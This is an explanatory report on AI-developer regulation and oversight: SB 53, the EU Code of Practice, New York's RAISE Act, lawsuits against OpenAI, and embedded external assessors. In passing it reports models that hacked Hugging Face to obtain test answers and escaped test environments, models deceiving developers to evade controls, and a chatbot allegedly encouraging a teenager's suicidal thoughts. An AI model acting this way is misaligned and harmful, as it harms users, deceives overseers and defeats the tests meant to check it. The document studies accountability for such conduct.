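If the invented company kept a record like Barlow's only by choice, it could stop at any time, and the hospital would have no right to read it. California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. Families and state governments have sued OpenAI, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside assessors work inside their offices. But as of December 2026, none of these laws requires a developer to get anyone else's permission before releasing a general-purpose model.

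### A duty to keep one's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one example, and it uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

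The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. In effect, the company must have some kind of gate, but it chooses the tests and the pass criterion, and it doesn't have to name a risk owner. It can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break the promises in its framework. If the law applied to the invented company, and its published framework called for ten days of expert tests, skipping them would be a violation. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which in the worked example equals the cost of half a day's delay. An approver with a 20% share of the harm gains $8 million by skipping the tests, so even if the fine were certain, a gain of $7 million would remain. Bad publicity may well matter more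 to a company than the fine.

A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, which addresses the kind of delay that Google and xAI were criticised for in 2025. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't have to name who approved the release. The law doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, so a developer might argue that an "experimental" release is exempt, but that would be hard to defend for a model that anyone can use.

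The whistleblower rules may do more for accountability than the reports. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous channel for such warnings and pass them to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Phoenix's Deputy Minister had no such channel. Even with one, a warning made ten days before a launch might not reach the directors until after it.

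### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

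Fortune reported OpenAI's reply that month. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It said indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, showed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

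OpenAI's reading could easily be what the framework's drafters intended, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause trouble. But OpenAI resolved the ambiguity itself, in favour of releasing a model it wanted to release. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so the exemption depended on an ability it could measure only indirectly.

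The Midas Project could complain but not sue for a penalty, because SB 53 lets only the Attorney General do that. The dispute also shows developers' lawyers that vague frameworks are safest, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of "ten days of expert tests".

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

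The Code's gate is firmer than California's. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves, in advance, and judge the result themselves. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must take measures before proceeding, such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

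The Code also comes close to requiring a risk owner. Under it, a company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if a board committee oversees the risks and the executives who own the risks also run the research or products that create them. Another executive, who doesn't run those activities, has to support and monitor the owners, and someone such as the head of internal audit has to check that the system works. This arrangement is close to Schuett's three lines of defence and, like the release structure proposed for the invented company, gives ownership to the people who can move a launch date. But the Code assigns responsibility by role, and the company doesn't have to tell the public who fills each role.

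Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This is much closer to a decision record than a system card is, though the hospital's managers would see at most a summary. OpenAI plans to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if it intends to release a more capable model within a month.

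Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that departs from the Code doesn't break the law merely by doing so, but it has to show that it met the Act's requirements another way.

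A fine on this scale could change the approver's decision. If the invented company had a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million. A 14% chance of paying that would outweigh the $8 million gained by skipping the tests. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which it probably wouldn't for a first breach.

### New York and the White House

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that New York, unlike California, will require developers to register, so the state will know whom to supervise, but that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days.

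The bill New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition would have let a court judge the release itself rather than the developer's paperwork, but the governor's amendments removed it. Developers had a fair objection to the prohibition, since there is no agreement on how much risk is unreasonable.

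In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to an Associated Press report, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

| Instrument | Does it require a gate? | Named risk owner? | Record or disclosure | What happens on a breach |
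|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only one that the developer writes | No | Public framework and a report at release; confidential summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, if the Attorney General sues |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, which judge the risk themselves | By role; no public name | Report to the AI Office, including how the company decided | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
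| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only one that the developer writes | No | Similar to California, plus registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | No | No; a board committee | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty |

### Models that never reach the public

Most of these duties begin when a developer offers a model to customers. Kwon and Casper explain why internal deployment can be more dangerous than public release. Staff may use a version that complies with any request, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders see none of this, whereas users, researchers and journalists notice problems in a publicly released model.

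They find three gaps, the first of which is uncertainty about what the laws cover. SB 53 addresses models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company but doesn't define the word. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the boundary between research and ordinary work is unclear at a company whose business is research. OpenAI applies the framework it wrote for these laws to internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

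Timing causes another gap. Every three months, developers covered by SB 53 send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A company could produce several versions of a model in that time, and the law doesn't specify which changes require an earlier update. Under the EU's rules, the provider decides whether a change is material enough to require a new assessment.

Finally, regulators depend on developers to tell them which internal models exist. California receives summaries of the assessments but not the evaluation data behind them, and it cannot independently verify the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. They call the problem circular because a regulator must already have some information to know what to ask for.

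The Hugging Face breach may fall into such a gap. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the breach apparently injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that covers models that hacked another company to find the answers to a test.

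### The business that uses the model

A developer often sells its model to another business, which builds it into a product or lets it act on the business's behalf. *Final Authority in AI Governance*, by Wang (2026), considers whether the developer or the business should decide if an AI system may take a consequential action, such as changing a customer's account. Wang gives the final say to the business, because it knows its own contracts and regulators and will suffer if the action goes wrong, while a developer with this power would have "authority without consequence".

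Wang accepts that developers often see a model's dangers first, so he leaves them strong authority over whether to release it. This division seems sensible, although Wang works for a company and is promoting a method he devised for recording such decisions. The difficulty at the evaluation gate is that a business can't sensibly accept a residual risk the developer never measured. If the invented company sold its model to a bank without mentioning the missing expert tests, the bank would unknowingly bear the consequences.

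The AI Act splits the duties similarly. Providers of general-purpose models must tell businesses that build on those models what the models can and can't do. Under Article 26, businesses that use high-risk systems must monitor how the systems work, keep logs and assign people to oversee them. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, as National Law Review reported in July 2026.

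Neither set of duties would help the hypothetical hospital much, because it didn't develop the model and wasn't a business using it. Someone in that position would usually demand an explanation by suing.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed it to foster emotional dependence.

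The parents also allege that OpenAI brought the launch forward to get ahead of a Google event and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Published accounts of GPT-4o's testing had attributed the launch date to unnamed "leaders". The parents made Altman a defendant, which gave him a reason to answer for the launch date.

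OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the terms of use, including a rule that minors need a parent's consent. OpenAI had already denied cutting corners on the tests.

The hurried testing matters more for some legal claims than for others. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, strict product liability requires the parents to prove that it was defective and that the defect was a substantial cause of the death. They don't have to prove carelessness, just as the families in the Cutter case didn't. Under one California test for defective design, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

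To prove negligence, the parents have to show that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently and that this would probably have made a difference. The second part is harder because the week of testing that insiders described mainly covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and another month of it might not have revealed how the model behaved in a long conversation with a distressed teenager. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which suggests a test it could have run.

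Who approved a release matters most for punitive damages. In California, a plaintiff can generally get these from a company only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the wrong. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have good reason to find out who approved a release, and companies have a reason to leave that person's name out of their records.

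### California sues over the tests

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous.

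CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit's main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Reports of the suit don't mention SB 53. The older laws don't depend on what OpenAI promised in its framework, and they may allow much larger remedies than SB 53's $1 million per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

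OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Bonta's office attributes at least 80 incidents to OpenAI, though other developers' models also escaped from tests. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) noted that no court had tested any of the allegations.

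Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. If Bonta is right, even a state that can demand documents has struggled to get answers from the company. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so the case may establish what the company did without settling which executive has to answer for it.

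### Assessors inside OpenAI

An outside assessor who already works inside the developer might find a problem before anyone needs a subpoena. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development.

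Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a different task.

Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, data and training results, and can question unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

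METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI admits that this work is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is more like a contractor's than an inspector's.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They accept no payment from OpenAI and will report publicly which requests for access it refused. But OpenAI can ask them to remove non-public information from their report, and they can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are also the models the law covers least.

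None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. However, Transluce can take a dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings, and the board can reverse a release. In 2022, OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee after a meeting, so a direct report from outsiders would be a considerable improvement. The report would help only if it arrived in time, and the assessors' schedules don't follow OpenAI's launch dates.

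### Employee-like access

Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

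Letting a company approve its assessors is less serious than letting it choose whom they interview. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any company might do before giving outsiders access to its secrets. Phoenix's executives could choose whom their reviewers interviewed, and the reviewers wrongly concluded that the system was ready.

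If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. A worried tester would probably hesitate to make contact. SB 53 may not protect her, because its list of people to whom employees can safely report doesn't include outside assessors. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

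OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an assessor may see a great deal about one training run and nothing about the decision to release the model.

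Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired were among the sharpest critics. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason for the firings was inappropriate sharing of information while working with outsiders. He doesn't judge whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

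Mowshowitz welcomes all four projects, but his other objection, which matters most for evaluation gates, is that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic had announced a broader arrangement with METR a month earlier. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal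 was justified, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

METR therefore has much more freedom at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where it will study one training run. But it is the only assessor on these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, and groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

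Six researchers may also be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their time just keeping up. When outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the breach, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

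Bank examiners also answer to a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR's announced rights at Anthropic are to inspect, ask questions and publish its findings, and Anthropic can end the arrangement because it is voluntary. If METR reported that Anthropic had skipped an evaluation gate, customers and regulators could act on the report, but Anthropic would still decide whether to withdraw the model.

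Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. OpenAI and the outside assessor Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release models. They haven't settled the details, including whether Transluce could question the person who makes those decisions.
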